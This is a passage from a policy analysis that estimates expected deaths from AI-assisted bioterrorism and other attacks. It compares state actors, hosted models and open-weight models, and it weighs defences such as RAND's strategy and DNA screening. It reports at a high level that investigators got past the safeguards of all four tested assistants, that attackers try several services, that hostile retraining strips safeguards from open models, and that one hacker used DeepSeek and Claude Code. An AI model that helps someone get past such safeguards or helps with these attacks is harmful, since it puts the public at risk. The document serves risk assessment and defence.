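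GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* makes a more careful calculation for one kind of attack, an epidemic started by a lone attacker. It converts capability test results into expected deaths per year and compares the author's estimates with those of six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). Each person gave a low, middle and high figure, which is better than a single number because the ranges show how much the answer depends on judgement.

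### When the order changes

Open weights carry the most risk with these inputs, but a lower success rate for independent attackers can reverse the ranking. If the rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, open weights account for 200 deaths a year, the same as direct state use. If it falls to 1 in 10,000, open weights account for four deaths a year and hosted models for one, so even state transfer ranks above both. Most of the risk therefore comes from governments if novices keep failing in the laboratory, at least for weapons that require laboratory work.

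Open weights remain the largest route across the published estimates of how far open models lag, which run from about three to eight months. They account for 600 deaths at a three-month lag and 267 at eight months, and would equal direct state use only at nine months. A longer lag still saves lives, provided defenders use the extra time.

Hosted models would carry as much risk as open weights if 40 percent of would-be attackers got usable answers instead of 10 percent. GAO's investigators got past all four assistants they tested, though ordinary attackers may be less patient. Attackers can also try more than one service. Suppose an attacker can try ten equally capable services, each with an independent 10 percent chance of letting him through. His chance of getting through at least one is 65 percent, which would put hosted models first with 650 deaths. The attempts wouldn't be independent,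 since a request blocked by one service will often be blocked by others, but a strong safeguard at one company reduces the risk less when its competitors have weak ones.

The size of the worst case can outweigh every other factor. If governments' attacks killed 40,000 people on average, direct state use would tie with open weights. But if one in a thousand successful attacks by independent attackers started an epidemic that killed five million people, the average attack would kill about 5,500 people instead of 500, and the expected deaths from open weights would rise from 400 to 4,400. Over 90 percent of that total would come from the epidemic, which is very unlikely in any given year and whose probability nobody can measure.

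The order also depends on whether one counts all the harm or only the harm AI adds. If independent attackers would have succeeded one time in 400 without AI, AI adds 300 of the 400 deaths on the open-weight route and 75 of the 100 on the hosted one. A government needs less help from AI. If AI raises its chance of success from 40 to 50 percent, AI adds only 40 of the 200 deaths from direct state use, which then ranks below hosted models. People who rank governments first are often counting all the harm, while people who fear open models are often counting only what AI adds, so they disagree less than they seem to.

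### Nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber attacks

Governments account for nearly all the risk from nuclear weapons. A group without uranium or plutonium has almost no chance of building a weapon, whichever AI model it uses. The remaining routes are direct state use, theft and, less probably, transfer. AI adds little to the danger from a government that already has nuclear weapons and decides to use them.

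Biology has the widest range of possible outcomes. RAND's Steph Guerra says model safeguards might stop a lone actor but won't by themselves slow a sophisticated state with a bioweapons programme. Governments therefore pose the largest danger if they choose to attack. AI probably helps small teams with some scientific training the most, and they could use open models. War on the Rocks warns that adversaries can now use computers to design threats that evade surveillance systems built for natural pathogens. That helps a government or a skilled team much more than a novice, who still has to make the pathogen.

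Longterm Wiki's *Bioweapons* reports a survey in which experts thought advanced AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.3 percent to 1.5 percent. It is a weak source because it is a machine-compiled summary. If such an epidemic killed 100,000 people, the increase would amount to 1,200 expected deaths a year, three times the open-weight total in the table. According to the same summary, experts think safeguards could bring the risk nearly back to 0.3 percent. Filters on hosted models alone couldn't do that if attackers had an equally capable open model.

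A single chemical attack can kill thousands, but the harm doesn't spread from person to person, so its worst case is much smaller than that of a contagious pathogen. Judging by the historical record, governments pose the greatest chemical risk. Whether a model is hosted or open matters less than in other fields because much of the basic chemistry is old and published. Still, Casper already sees some danger. He cites the Red Fort attack in India, in which he says people consulted AI models about harmful compounds such as ricin.

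Open-weight models are arguably the riskiest route for cyberattacks, because the model can do much of the work itself. An attacker can run many copies, retry after each failure and leave no records with a provider. Governments may still cause the largest single loss, as Russia did with NotPetya. Criminals usually want to be paid, so they have a reason to keep the victim in business, but software that spreads by itself can do far more damage than its author intended. Over the next year or so, most of the growth in risk will probably come from independent attackers who use open or poorly guarded models.

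### Why analysts fear open models when attackers rent hosted ones

Most documented misuse involves hosted models. Providers' records make those cases easier to find, but the Boko Haram interviews suggest that some attackers also prefer hosted models.

Offenders choose open models when privacy matters more to them than quality. Casper says that open models are the "tool of choice" for people who produce images of child sexual abuse, because they can work offline and there are few opportunities for anyone to moderate the content. A small model is good enough for that crime. The same could happen with other crimes once an open model is good enough for them and hosted services get better at catching offenders.

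An attacker can also use both open-weight and closed models. According to the security company CrowdStrike, as Ya Libnan reports, a hacker from China allegedly used Chinese-developed models, including DeepSeek, to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. He then asked Claude Code for help finding places to sell it. DeepSeek also offers a hosted service, so he may not have run the model himself. Counting cases by the model used can mislead, because this one would appear in Anthropic's records even if the break-in had depended on another model.

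The fear of open models is also mostly about the future. *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but warns against treating this as evidence of safety while their abilities grow so fast. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a 2026 forum post, criticises Dario Amodei for relying on guardrails that offer little or no defence once a model is open.

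These arguments are sound as far as they go, but people could use them to excuse a lack of evidence forever. A fair test is to see which models are behind the worst cyberattacks in the year after open models match the hacking skills of Mythos 5. Victims can often examine what the intruder left on their systems, and police can search seized computers. If investigators keep finding hosted models, analysts should rank hosted models higher. If open models begin to appear in those cases, the present record will have been a poor guide to their risk.

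### Which defences reach which route

Guerra's team at RAND designed its strategy to prevent a pandemic-scale biological attack. Guerra told Axios that the strategy's measures have to reinforce one another. This is because each of its four parts leaves some routes open, as the table shows.

| Part of RAND's strategy | Direct state use | State transfer | Hosted models | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
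| Controlling information | Little effect | Little effect | Strong effect | Effective only before release |
| Withholding materials | Little effect | Depends on what the sponsor supplies | Strong effect | Strong effect |
| Detecting misuse early | Some effect | Some effect | Strong effect, helped by providers' records | Some effect |
| Responding and tracing | Main deterrent | Main deterrent | Fewer deaths, weak deterrent | Fewer deaths, weak deterrent |

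The ratings are judgements about biological attacks. They would look different for cyberattacks, where there are hardly any materials to withhold.

Deterrence works best on governments, which have territory, armies and leaders who want to survive. It does little against a cult that welcomes disaster or an attacker who intends to die. The Center for Global Security Research (2026), based at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, recommends separate strategies for particular actors and types of biological attack. It notes that most experts expect attackers to use biological weapons covertly, which makes it essential to trace an attack to its source.

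Provider monitoring covers only people who use hosted models, but it can catch misuse before any harm is done. Guerra wants providers to combine it with managed access, which means defining who counts as a legitimate researcher and giving those people the strongest tools. Researchers already get access to sensitive human genome data this way. Tighter filters can also hinder defenders, as when hosted models refused to analyse the July attack for Hugging Face. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), Hugging Face still recommended keeping safeguards on hosted systems and advised defenders to have a vetted model on their own machines for work that hosted models refuse.

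Checks before release are the last chance to control an open model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers test for the worst misuse, including what someone could do by deliberately retraining the model. It also recommends tools for tracing harmful models to their origin, which would help investigators after an attack. Making safeguards more durable has proved difficult. Casper says that careful selection of training data makes a model about ten times harder to tamper with, but that current techniques withstand at best a couple of hundred steps of hostile retraining. Someone with a rented computer could easily run more steps than that.

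Gene-synthesis screening doesn't depend on which model the attacker used. Companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous organism and has a good reason to want it. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) warns that AI-designed sequences can evade traditional screening. Updated software now catches 97 percent of threats, according to Longterm Wiki, but only at the companies that run it. A government can avoid the check by making its own DNA. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) therefore also recommends enforcing existing controls on materials and equipment and improving outbreak surveillance and tracing.

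Money can sometimes save more lives when it is spent on a smaller risk. Suppose hosted providers improve their filters and cut usable access from 10 to 1 percent. In the table's example, 18 of the 20 people with access lose it, which would save 90 lives a year if none of them switched to another route. If 40 percent of them turn to an open model instead, they cause 36 deaths, so the filters save 54 lives. Suppose instead that an open-weight developer holds back its model, but a competitor publishes an equally capable one two weeks later. The lag grows from 6 to 6.5 months, which saves only about 33 lives, even though the open-weight route is four times as deadly as the hosted one.

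In the same example, an agreement among all the leading open developers to wait three more months would save 200 lives, far more than one company waiting alone. DNA screening could help without such an agreement. If half of the would-be attackers chose biology and screening stopped half of those, expected deaths on the open-weight route would fall by 100. None of these measures would prevent many of the 200 deaths from direct state use, which depend mainly on whether governments expect to be caught and punished.
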